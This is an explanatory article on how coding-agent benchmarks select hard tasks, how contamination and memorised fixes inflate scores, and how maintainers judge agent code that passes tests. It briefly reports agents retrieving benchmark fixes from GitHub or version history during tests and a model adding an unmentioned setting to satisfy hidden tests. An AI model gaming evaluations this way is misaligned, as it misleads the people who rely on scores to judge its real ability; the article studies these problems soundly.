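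How well a task separates agents depends on *p*, the share of agents that solve it. Two agents picked at random get different results with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 50% when half of all agents solve the task, 18% when nine in ten do, and 2% when 99 in 100 do.

Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, leads to the same measure. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, use its simplest form for coding agents:

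**chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))**

If *p* is now the chance that a particular agent solves the task, a small increase in ability raises *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times that increase. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is also the information the task gives about the agent's ability. It is largest at *p* = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and falls to 0.21 at *p* = 0.3 or 0.7 and to about 0.05 at *p* = 0.05. A task that today's agents almost never solve is therefore a poor way to compare them, although it may become informative as agents improve.

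### Smaller sets of tasks

In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) tested a simple rule that keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, for example, it kept 39 of 89. An eighth benchmark, SciCode, had only four tasks in the range, too few for the rule to work.

The study compared this rule with other ways of choosing the same number of tasks. For every method, the study chose tasks without using results from the agents being ranked. The table shows how closely the resulting rankings matched those from the full benchmarks. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

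| Tasks kept | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Solved by 30–70% of agents | 0.910 |
| Easiest | 0.894 |
| Spread evenly over levels of difficulty | 0.875 |
| Added one by one to predict full scores | 0.842 |
| Random | 0.816 |
| Hardest | 0.638 |

The easiest tasks did well partly because many of these benchmarks are hard, so on four of the eight they were nearly the same set as the tasks in the 30–70% range. The hardest tasks did worst because most agents failed them, so a few lucky successes could decide the agents' order.

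A reduced set of tasks is better for ranking agents than for estimating their scores on the full benchmark. When Ndzomga tested agents with unfamiliar scaffolds, the rankings stayed accurate but the predicted scores became much less accurate. Ndzomga therefore recommends reporting only rankings from a reduced set, and running the full benchmark again after a large jump in ability.

Estimating a full score from a few tasks requires a correction for their difficulty. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) made this correction using results from earlier systems on SWE-bench Verified. With 20 random tasks, the uncorrected share of tasks solved differed from the full score by an average of 8.2 points. Correcting for difficulty with an item response model reduced the error to 4.8 points, and adding records of the agents' actions reduced it to 4.3. When the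 model was also used to choose each next task based on the results so far, the error was 3.4 points.

### How a filter can create a gap between equal models

Suppose two models each solve 300 of 500 tasks, and both solve 240 of the same tasks. To make the benchmark harder, the designer keeps only the 200 tasks that the first model failed. The second model solved 60 of these (300 minus the 240 that both solved).

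| Task set | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 tasks | 60% | 60% |
| The 200 that the first model failed | 0% | 30% |
| The 200 that the second model failed | 30% | 0% |

The 30-point gap comes entirely from the choice of filter, and using the other model as the filter reverses it. Leaderboard figures from Liu and colleagues show the same effect with real systems. One of the two leaders failed 104 tasks, and the other solved 18 of those. If only those 104 tasks were kept, the first would score 0% and the second 17%.

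The filter also concentrates broken tasks. Suppose 25 of the 500 tasks are impossible to pass. The first model fails all 25, so they all stay, and their share rises from 5% to 12.5%:

**share after filtering = share before filtering / share of tasks kept = 5% / 40% = 12.5%**

A stricter filter that kept only 50 tasks, including all 25 broken ones, would leave a benchmark in which half the tasks were broken. The starting figure of 5% is realistic, or even low. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were invalid, and OpenAI's later audits found higher shares in both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

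Researchers observed both effects before coding agents existed. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used 18 language models, one at a time, to filter easy questions out of four language-understanding datasets. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with one of the strongest models. The models' ranking changed depending on which model was the filter. Models built on the same base as the filter did especially badly, even though the researchers had trained them separately for the test. Human labelers had also disagreed about the answers to an unusually large share of the remaining questions.

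### Fresh runs and separate panels

Running the filtering model again removes part of the bias, because agents don't get the same result every time. Suppose the first model in the example always solves 200 of the 500 tasks, solves another 200 half the time, and never solves the last 100. In one run it solves about 300. The 200 failures are the 100 tasks it never solves plus about 100 that it happened to miss. On a fresh run it would solve about 50 of these 200 tasks, or 25%. The second model would still score about 30% on average, because its results weren't used to select the tasks.

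Fresh runs help less when the filter is stricter. If the designer kept only tasks that the first model had failed five times in a row, about 106 would remain, and that model would solve about 3% of them on a fresh run. Almost all of them would be tasks that this model can't do, even if another model could easily solve many of them.

Using a panel of other models to choose the tasks avoids this direct bias. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, examined panels that drop a task when enough of their members solve it. One model's vote matters only when the other votes don't already decide whether the task stays. In that case, the panel keeps the task only if the model fails it. So a model's own vote can never raise its score if the benchmark scores the same answers that were used for the vote.

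Li measured this penalty by simulating panels with old results from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks. Taking part in a panel of eight models lowered a model's score by 4.07 points on average. In a panel of 96, the average drop was only 0.39 points, because a single vote rarely changed which tasks were selected. About a third of the penalty remained when the models were scored on a differently worded version of the same tasks. Their answers to that version had not counted as votes, so this result is similar to the effect of fresh runs.

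Related models can also score lower, though by less. In another of Li's simulations, four of the eight panel members came from the same model family. Other models in that family, which had no vote, scored an average of 0.66 points lower than they did with a more varied panel.

Choosing hard tasks doesn't always change the ranking of models more than choosing the same number of tasks at random would. BigCodeBench-Hard has 148 tasks, chosen partly because fewer than half of a panel of models solved them. Of the 11,628 pairs of models that Li compared, 935 ranked in a different order on this set than on the full benchmark. Random sets of 148 tasks usually changed the order of 615 to 975 pairs.

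Designers can also predict difficulty from the tasks themselves. Ge and colleagues trained a model to do this from the issue, the tests, the reference solution and the state of the repository. On all four coding benchmarks they tried, its predictions for new tasks were better than assuming that each agent's usual success rate applied to every task. A designer could use this method to choose hard tasks without running the agents to be ranked. But the predictions still depend on which tasks were difficult for earlier agents, so some bias toward or against particular kinds of model could remain.

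### How three benchmarks choose hard tasks

SWE-bench Pro filters tasks by size, without using a model, and leaves out changes of roughly ten lines or fewer. This rule would exclude many of the quick fixes in SWE-bench Verified. It can't penalize a model for having helped select the tasks, but size is only a rough guide to difficulty. Deng and colleagues reported that most leading models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified, while the best scores on SWE-bench Pro were about 23%. The size rule probably explains only part of that drop, since the benchmarks also differ in their projects, descriptions and tests.

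*ContextBench* (2026), which measures how well agents find the code they need, used both task properties and agents' results to choose hard tasks. It pooled 4,497 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and two other benchmarks, and removed duplicates to leave 3,100. It then narrowed these to 1,500 candidates, favoring tasks that few agents on the public leaderboards had solved, or whose edits spanned many files or were far apart in the code. A manual review removed tasks that only looked difficult, such as renaming a variable in many files, and left 1,136.

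The builders don't list the leaderboard agents whose results they used, but some of those agents were probably also among the ones they tested. For example, they tested GPT-5 with the scaffold SWE-agent, a combination Deng and colleagues had already run on SWE-bench Pro. The bias from any single agent is probably small if many others contributed results. But on a 500-task version of the benchmark, the five scaffolds tested with GPT-5 resolved between 45.2% and 51.2% of the tasks, so even a small bias could change their order.

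*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is the newest of the three benchmarks and explains its difficulty filter the least clearly. Experienced engineers wrote tasks for codebases they knew, and the team selected the final 100 for difficulty "against current frontier models." The tasks cover 87 open-source projects, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. Solutions can earn partial credit, and each score is the average of five runs per task.

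| Model | Score | Runs with full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% |

Vrdoljak and colleagues don't name the models used for the final selection or give the score a task had to stay below. The only model they name from the earlier stages is Claude Opus 5, which each author ran five times on their own task and which isn't among the seven models in the table. If its results also guided the selection, the filter may have disadvantaged the related Claude models and made Opus 5.5's measured lead too small. If GPT-6 Astra was one of the selecting models, its score could be too low instead. The scored runs came after the selection, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove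 it.

The filter is probably not the only reason Fable 5.1 ranks third, since the model also trails both leaders on FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2. The size of the gap is less certain, because Fable 5.1 is 17 to 21 points behind them here but 6 to 13 points behind on the other two benchmarks.

The order of the top two is uncertain even without the filter. Opus 5.5 leads by 3.6 points, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from a 1.4-point lead for GPT-6 Astra to a 9.7-point lead for Opus 5.5. The researchers also discarded and repeated 27 Opus 5.5 runs that had reached a limit on steps or output, and they report no such runs for GPT-6 Astra. If those 27 runs came from tasks of average difficulty for Opus 5.5, counting them as zeros would lower its score to about 64%, practically level with GPT-6 Astra.

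### What a low score means

A low score on tasks chosen for difficulty shows that an agent often fails on similar tasks, but not how often it fails on work in general. If hard tasks made up a fifth of a team's work, an agent that solved 30% of them and 95% of the rest would succeed on 82% of the work. This calculation requires the share of hard tasks and the agent's success rate on the easier ones. ExpertCrowd-SWE provides neither, and it doesn't report how many sound tasks its builders dropped for being too easy. The 67.3% score also isn't comparable with a resolve rate, because most of Opus 5.5's runs earned only partial credit.

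When every agent fails a task, the task needs checking, because such tasks in SWE-bench Verified often had overly strict tests. ExpertCrowd-SWE has better safeguards. Its reference solutions must earn full marks, an unchanged repository must earn zero, and 35 tasks include a different valid solution that the grader must accept. Even so, all seven models scored between 2.3% and 2.7% on the hardest task, which involves a compiler. The task may be very difficult, but such similar scores could also result from a grading problem. The researchers plan an independent audit of the graders.

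Filtered benchmarks are often small, which adds random error. For 100 pass/fail tasks and a success rate of 65%, the standard error is:

**√(0.65 × 0.35 / 100) ≈ 0.048, or about 5 percentage points**

The usual 95% margin is about twice the standard error, or 9 points either way. ExpertCrowd-SWE's margin for Opus 5.5 is only 4.7 points, because with partial credit and repeated runs, scores vary less from task to task than they would if each task were run once and marked pass or fail.

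Running the agents more often would barely reduce this margin, because most of the uncertainty comes from which 100 tasks are in the benchmark. Vrdoljak and colleagues found that chance differences between runs accounted for a margin of only 1.9 points for Opus 5.5.

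## How much do models already know of the tasks?

The rules for choosing benchmark tasks almost guarantee that the solutions are public. A SWE-bench task, for example, must have tests and a fix that maintainers have merged into a popular project's code. AI companies train their models on large amounts of public code. If a model's training data included a benchmark's tasks or solutions, its score may reflect memory as well as skill. Researchers call this problem contamination.

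A model can learn a fix without seeing the original pull request, because the fix stays in every later copy of the project until someone rewrites that code. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) searched The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training models, and found all 12 SWE-bench Verified projects and about 79% of the fixes. AI companies rarely disclose their training data, but it very likely includes the same projects.

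An agent may remember the fix itself. Or it may remember only a name that the hidden tests require, which is enough to pass a test that would reject most other correct solutions. It may also know the project well enough to go straight to the right file, as an experienced Django developer would, but that knowledge doesn't help with a company's private code.

Agents can also find the fix on GitHub during the test. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports that they can find it in the project's own version history too. Benchmark builders can prevent this by blocking websites and deleting the later history, but neither measure removes what a model learned in training.

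### What three models could recite

For its February 2026 study, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 received the description, the human fix and the tests, and had up to 15 turns per task to draw out details. After each turn, another model rated how much new information about the task the answer contained. For the strongest cases, a further check confirmed that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

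All three models reproduced fixes or task text for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash received only the ID of the Django username task and produced the full patch, including the change from `$` to `\Z` and the line numbers. Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment from the code of Astropy, an astronomy library. GPT-5.2 received a hint about a database query that Django should skip when the username is missing. It named the right file and function and wrote the exact new condition, including a check for a missing password that the hint didn't mention.

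Such knowledge can raise a score, as with django-14725, whose tests require a setting, `edit_only`, that the task description doesn't mention. GPT-5.2 recalled the setting, noted that the code it had been given might predate it, and decided to add it because hidden tests would check the new behavior. According to OpenAI, the model learned of the setting from Django's release notes. Removing the human fixes from the training data therefore would not have prevented this.

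The 31 almost impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved, including this one, account for 6.2 percentage points of its score. That figure doesn't measure how much the model gained from exposure, because the model may have guessed well on some of these tasks, and exposure may also have helped it on ordinary ones.

Counting the tasks a model can recite wouldn't measure the gain from exposure either. Suppose a model can recite 100 of the 500 fixes. If it would have solved 90 of those tasks anyway, exposure adds at most ten tasks, or two points, but if it would have solved only 40, exposure could add up to 12 points. The username fix changes one symbol in two places, so a current model could probably find it without having seen it. In an ordinary run, a model may also fail to recall a fix that it could recite after 15 rounds of questions, or it may benefit from material it can't recite.

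### Estimating the effect on scores

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave models an issue and the name of the project, but no code, and asked which file needed fixing. OpenAI's o3 named the correct file for 76% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. Some issues mention the file, so the researchers also calculated results without those issues.

In a second test, they deleted the functions that the human fix had changed and asked models to write them again from the issue and the rest of the file. They then measured how many five-token sequences in the answer also appeared in the human version. (A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or symbol.)

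| Source of the issues | Right file, o3 | Matching sequences, Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 70% | 34.9% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 63% | 28.7% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 50% | 18.2% |
| Other popular projects | 47% | 13.9% |

In both columns, the largest drop is between old and new issues from the same projects. This suggests that the models knew the older code or the tasks themselves, not just the general layout of the projects. But the results can't be converted directly into points on the benchmark. An agent with access to the code can search for the right file, so it gains less from remembering the file's name. The functions that Claude models wrote also matched the fixed code only a few percentage points better than they matched the buggy code, so most of what the models reproduced was code that the fix didn't change.

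To estimate the effect on scores directly, Wu and colleagues removed, for each model, the SWE-bench Verified tasks whose fixes were still in the project's code when the model's training data ended. Without those tasks, the scores of the top ten systems on the October 2025 leaderboard fell by 4.1 to 8.3 points. The older GPT-4's score fell further, from 22.4% to 12.9%.

The remaining tasks are harder, so part of this drop has nothing to do with memory. For most of the top ten systems, tasks of one to four hours make up 14% of the remaining set and 8% of the full benchmark. The leading system, TRAE, dropped from 78.8% to 74.7%. If its success rate in each time band had stayed the same, the new mix of tasks alone would have lowered its score to 76.3%. Correcting for the mix of tasks reduces the drops for all ten systems to about two to five points.

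The corrected figures may still be too high or too low. The remaining tasks may be harder within each time band, since large fixes are more likely than small ones to have been partly rewritten later, and this would exaggerate the effect. However, models could still have learned about these tasks from release notes, discussions or older copies of the code, in which case the true effect is larger. A gain of a few points is a reasonable estimate for the leading systems of 2025, and would be enough to reorder systems with similar scores.

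Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, kept the same tasks but made the code look unfamiliar. They renamed files, classes and functions throughout each project, so Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reworded the issues, and reordered and rewrote some of the code near the fix without changing what it did.

Changing the tasks in SWE-bench Verified lowered resolve rates by 6.0 to 14.4 points across four models. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, dropped from 72.8% to 66.8%, and GPT-5.4 mini from 46.8% to 35.6%. Renaming had the largest effect of any individual change, while rewording the issue had almost none.

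Lost familiarity may not explain all of these drops. Changing `QuerySet` to `LedgerSuite` also removes a clue that the code deals with database queries, which could slow down even someone who had never seen Django. To check this, the researchers made the same changes to 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4 mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the changes. This supports the memory explanation only weakly, because losing the same proportion of successes as on SWE-bench Verified would have meant solving only four or five fewer tasks, a difference that could easily disappear by chance.

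### Scores on newer tasks

A model can't remember a fix that nobody had written when its training data ended. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, therefore built a system that keeps collecting new Python tasks from GitHub. They ran the same models on SWE-bench Verified and on tasks from March and April 2025, with the same scaffold and five runs per task:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | New tasks |
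|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, March 2025 version | 39.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek V3, December 2024 version | 35.2% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% |

Whatever the cause, lower scores on new tasks are a good reason not to expect a model to match its old score on similar new work. They are evidence of contamination only to the extent that the old and new tasks are otherwise alike, and SWE-bench Verified and SWE-rebench differ in several ways. Developers screened SWE-bench Verified by hand, whereas SWE-rebench relied on a language model that judged the quality of a task's tests correctly only 67% of the time. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tasks may be unclear or unsolvable, which would lower scores even for a model with no memory of either set. The new tasks also come from a much wider range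 of projects.

Comparing the two DeepSeek versions avoids some of these problems because both attempted the same tasks. The March version scored 4.5 points higher on SWE-bench Verified but 0.6 points lower on the new tasks, so its apparent improvement didn't carry over. More exposure to the old tasks could explain this, as could training that mainly improved the model at tasks of that kind.

In *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) collected 1,319 tasks from issues opened since January 2024 in 93 Python projects. They too found that the same agents and models did worse on these tasks than on SWE-bench. The projects again differ from those in SWE-bench, and an automated process selected the tasks. Some of the tasks may not have been new to the models, since the collection begins more than a year before the study. The fixes are also as public as those in SWE-bench, so the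 next generation of models may train on them, which is why Zhang and colleagues planned monthly updates.

A model whose training data ended before either set of tasks was released could help separate the effects of memory and difficulty. Suppose this model scored ten points lower on the newer set, while a model exposed only to the older set scored 18 points lower. The difference in difficulty would then account for an estimated ten points and exposure for about eight, assuming the newer tasks are harder for both models to the same degree. Equal scores on old and new tasks don't rule out contamination, because the new tasks might be easier.

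### Scores on private code

One of SWE-bench Pro's two defenses against contamination is to take its public tasks from projects with copyleft licenses, which require anyone who distributes a modified version of the code to share it under the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage AI companies from training on the code. The licenses can't prevent such training, but when OpenAI questioned models about the tasks, it found fewer and milder signs of contamination than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model recited a complete fix word for word.

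The other defense is a set of 276 tasks from the private code of 18 startups. All the models that Deng and colleagues tested on both sets did worse on the private one:

| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% |

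The drop for GPT-5 is too large to be due to chance in the choice of tasks, but the drop for Opus 4.1 is not. The public scores come from runs with a cost limit of $2 per task. In another set of public results, Sonnet 4 scored 42.7%, which would make its drop to the private score 34 points instead of 8.5.

Newer models also do worse on the private tasks than on the public ones. As of September 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 43.4% on the private leaderboard that Deng and colleagues started, 15.7 points below its public score. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led both leaderboards, though it scored 10 points lower on the private tasks.

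Privacy may not be the only reason for these drops. Startup code may have less documentation or follow more unusual conventions than a well-known open-source project, which would make it harder to work with even if a model had seen neither. The private tests may also be better or worse than the public ones, but outsiders can't audit the private tasks the way OpenAI audited the public set.

A third part of SWE-bench Pro, with 858 unpublished tasks from other public copyleft projects, could help distinguish between these explanations. If models did worse on these tasks than on the published ones, the most likely reason would be exposure to the benchmark itself, because the type of code is the same. If they did equally well on both but worse on the startup code, the code would be the more likely cause. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, says it won't publish results for this set on its public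 leaderboards.

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports results for ten tasks on private code that the company licensed from other businesses. Each agent attempted every task eight times. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code led with 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra in Codex with 33.8%.

One task is to fix a billing service so that each business charges the right tax. The agent has to follow different rules for different customers, request rates from an outside tax service and report completed sales to it. The instructions are a single paragraph, and the agent must find the remaining details in the code and connected tools.

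The same two models scored 67.4% and 74.1% on DeepSWE v1.1. Its builders wrote the tasks from scratch instead of taking them from existing pull requests, so remembered fixes are unlikely to explain much of the gap between DeepSWE and Real-SWE. Specific Labs also considers Real-SWE's instructions about as detailed as DeepSWE's, so the business rules and connected services in Real-SWE probably explain more of the gap.

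With only ten tasks, replacing one that an agent always fails with one that it always solves would raise its score by ten points, twice Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-6 Astra. Running each task eight times doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks.

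## Would project maintainers accept code that passes the tests?

Maintainers may reject code that passes every test. It may duplicate an existing function, ignore the project's conventions or be hard to change later. Maintainers look for such problems when they review a pull request because they will have to maintain the code.

In March 2026, METR compared test results with maintainers' judgments. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The changes came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. These models' test scores on the 95 issues were close to their scores on the full benchmark, so the sample wasn't unusually easy or hard.

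### How METR set up the review

The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, in private copies of each project as it was before the fix. They either accepted each change or asked for improvements, gave their main reason, and estimated how far it had come toward being mergeable. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each change, although the style of the code may sometimes have revealed this.

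Of the 296 changes, 265 passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 were the failed solutions that METR used to check for overly strict tests, and they don't count in the main results. METR assumed maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests.

The review was lenient in two ways. METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any, and it removed debugging files that the agents had left behind.

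The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the human-written reference solutions. Their projects had merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Many of these rejections were probably over small points, because the maintainers rated the average human change as about 90% of the way to being mergeable. METR used the 68% as a baseline for how often these reviewers accept good work:

**adjusted acceptance = share accepted / 0.68**

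If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted acceptance is 0.34 / 0.68 = 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because every reference solution passes the tests.

### About half of the passing changes fell short

The adjusted acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score across the five models, with a standard error of 2.7. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

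That half already allows for strict reviewers. Without that allowance, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 points below the test pass rate. About 56% of the agents' attempts passed the tests, so the maintainers accepted roughly 21% of all attempts, or a little under 40% of the passing ones. They accepted human changes almost twice as often as the agents' passing ones.

The standard error understates the uncertainty in the size of the gap because it leaves out the uncertainty in the baseline. The 68% baseline comes from only 47 human changes, so it has a margin of about 13 points either way. A baseline of 55% would shrink the gap to about 18 points, and one of 81% would widen it to about 30. Even so, there is little doubt that the gap exists.

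METR also tried an easier standard, counting a change as successful if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met this standard. The agents' scores were again roughly half their test scores, so disagreements over final details don't explain the gap.

The results for each project in METR (2026) vary a good deal. Standard errors are in brackets:

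| Project | Reviewers | Gap in points | Yearly growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 2 | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 1 | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 1 | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |
| All three | 4 | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |

The gap for pytest is about twice as large as the others. Pytest had only one reviewer, so the larger gap may reflect either higher standards at the project or a stricter reviewer.

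### Why maintainers rejected passing code

The maintainers could choose among three main reasons for rejecting a change. Its code could be poor quality, for example because it was verbose or didn't follow the project's standards. It could solve the issue but break other code. Or it could fail to fix the reported problem properly. Better tests might have caught the last two kinds of error, but a test that only checks what a program does can't detect verbose code.

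The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core failures among its passing changes. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved that quality. GPT-5 and Opus 4 had almost the same number of changes pass the tests (61 and 60), but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse.

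### Is the gap growing?

Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. This is weak evidence of a real difference, since the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 20 points and the estimate is based on five models. When METR left out GPT-5, which hadn't been the best model on the benchmark at its release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap between acceptance and the test score appeared to shrink. Without the adjustment, which divides acceptance by the baseline, the difference is clearer, at 15.5 points a year with a standard error of 4.6.

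Even a real difference wouldn't mean code quality was falling behind. Suppose maintainers always accept half of the changes that pass the tests. As the test score rises from 32% to 66%, roughly the range from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5, the gap between the test score and the acceptance rate grows from 16 to 33 points. Those models came out about 15 months apart, so the gap would grow by around 14 points a year even though maintainers were as likely to accept passing code as before.

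### What larger changes lacked

METR had found a similar problem in a smaller study, *Research Update* (August 2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib and three from the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The human-written solutions had taken maintainers 1.3 hours on average and changed more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 lines in the later study.

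The agent passed the human-written tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's own staff then reviewed one attempt for each of 15 issues, and judged none of the 15 mergeable. Only four of them had passed the tests:

| Problem | Passed the tests (4) | Failed the tests (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Too few tests | 100% | 91% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or type errors | 75% | 73% |
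| Other poor code quality | 50% | 64% |
| Core function wrong | 25% | 100% |

In this tiny sample, the changes that passed the tests had about as many problems outside their core functionality as those that failed.

One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting emoji, some of which consist of several characters joined together. The agent's function passed all 26 tests. But it included needless checks and didn't use a function the project already had for counting such characters. The agent also didn't provide adequate tests or documentation. METR estimated that a person could fix all this in 15 minutes.

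METR estimated that the four passing changes would need an average of 26 minutes of further work each, about a third of the time the maintainers had taken to write their own versions. These estimates are rough guesses by people who didn't maintain the projects. None of the four changes was judged acceptable, but with so few changes, the true acceptance rate could be as high as 60%. The study is mainly useful for showing what the tests didn't check, including whether a sizable new feature came with its own tests and documentation, which the March reviewers either ignored or rarely had to consider.

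Both projects have unusually high standards, and METR chose issues whose human solutions came with good tests. Agents might do better in a project whose maintainers care less about documentation, or worse on less clearly defined issues.

### Evidence on newer models

Both studies are now old for this field. The newest model in either is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and the best models now solve nearly all of SWE-bench Verified. It would be a mistake to halve the best models' scores based on METR's results.

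METR lists other limits of the March study. It used one benchmark and one scaffold. Projects normally run automatic checks on every pull request, but these no longer worked on the old versions of the code, so the maintainers had to judge without them. The issues were also years old, and maintainers may have recognized some of the human fixes, which could have raised the 68% baseline and made the agents look worse by comparison.

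Newer evidence comes from benchmarks that grade code quality, though usually with a language model in place of a maintainer. On Senior SWE-Bench, counting quality as well lowers the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra by about 23 points, close to the 24.2 points METR found. More than a third of their working solutions failed on quality, even though these models are about a year newer than the ones METR tested.

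FrontierCode gives maintainers a larger part in the grading. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task turning their own standards into criteria. Some criteria check that the agent changed only what it needed to. Another requires the agent's own tests to fail on the old code, since a test that passes there wouldn't have detected the problem. A language model judges readability, design and similar qualities.

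One of their tasks asks for a function called `LOG_WARNING()` that prints every warning in a program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line but printed the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way. But if a developer later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` prints, the remaining lines would still go to the error output. The maintainer had made it essential for all warnings to go through the function, so the solution scored zero.

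Some of the newer criteria are about correctness as well as style. In FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition put more weight on what it calls thoroughness. A task description may report a bug in one part of the code when a similar part has the same bug, and a thorough agent fixes both. Django's username bug, which affected two validators, was a simple example.

A low score on FrontierCode 2.0 can therefore reflect several kinds of failure, and we can't infer from it how much of a model's working code a maintainer would reject. Cognition, which also sells a coding agent, keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't easily check the criteria.

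### Merge rates in real projects

Maintainers already decide whether to merge thousands of agents' pull requests every month. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers 33,596 such pull requests on GitHub, of which 71.5% had been merged. METR's reviewers accepted human changes at a slightly lower rate.

The average merge rate depends heavily on one agent, OpenAI's Codex, which wrote about 65% of the pull requests and had 82.6% of them merged. Without Codex, the average drops to 51%. The rate also varies by type of work, from 84% for documentation to 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance improvements.

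Other samples can reverse the order of the agents. Claude Code's merge rate in this sample was 59%, well below Codex's, but *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimates an 84.3% chance of merging for Claude and 73.5% for Codex.

Like benchmark tasks, the changes counted in a merge rate have been selected. A developer chooses which jobs to give the agent and may discard bad results before submitting the rest. If an agent makes 100 changes, the developer submits the best 60, and maintainers merge 48 of those, the merge rate is 80%, but only 48% of the agent's changes were accepted.

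The person who merges a change may also have asked for it. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,105 agent-written performance fixes that had been either merged or rejected, and found that 57% were merged. For Codex, Claude Code and Cursor, the user who ran the agent merged 81% to 95% of the accepted fixes. Most of these users merged within an hour, nearly always without a written comment.

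Acceptance depended strongly on who submitted the fix. Maintainers accepted 77% of fixes from accounts that owned the project and 6% from accounts with no connection to it, although only 48 fixes came from the second group. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) also found in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* that facts about the submitter were the main predictors of merging, for both human and agent-written pull requests.

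A quick merge can let through code that doesn't work. The owner of wavesurfer.js, a library for displaying audio, merged a Codex fix after four minutes. The fix was meant to store frequency data so that zooming wouldn't recalculate it. But the code never recorded which audio the data belonged to, so it kept recalculating the data.

Qi and colleagues ran 30 merged fixes to see whether they delivered the promised improvement. Eighteen did, three fell short of the claim, and nine made no significant difference or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs that no test covered. The researchers chose fixes they could run and measure, so these shares may not apply to merged fixes in general.

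The evidence from after merging is more encouraging for agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Developers undid Codex's changes about half as often as human-written changes and Devin's about 1.3 times as often, with no clear difference for the other three agents. However, developers may have no reason to undo a fix that silently does nothing, like the one in wavesurfer.js.

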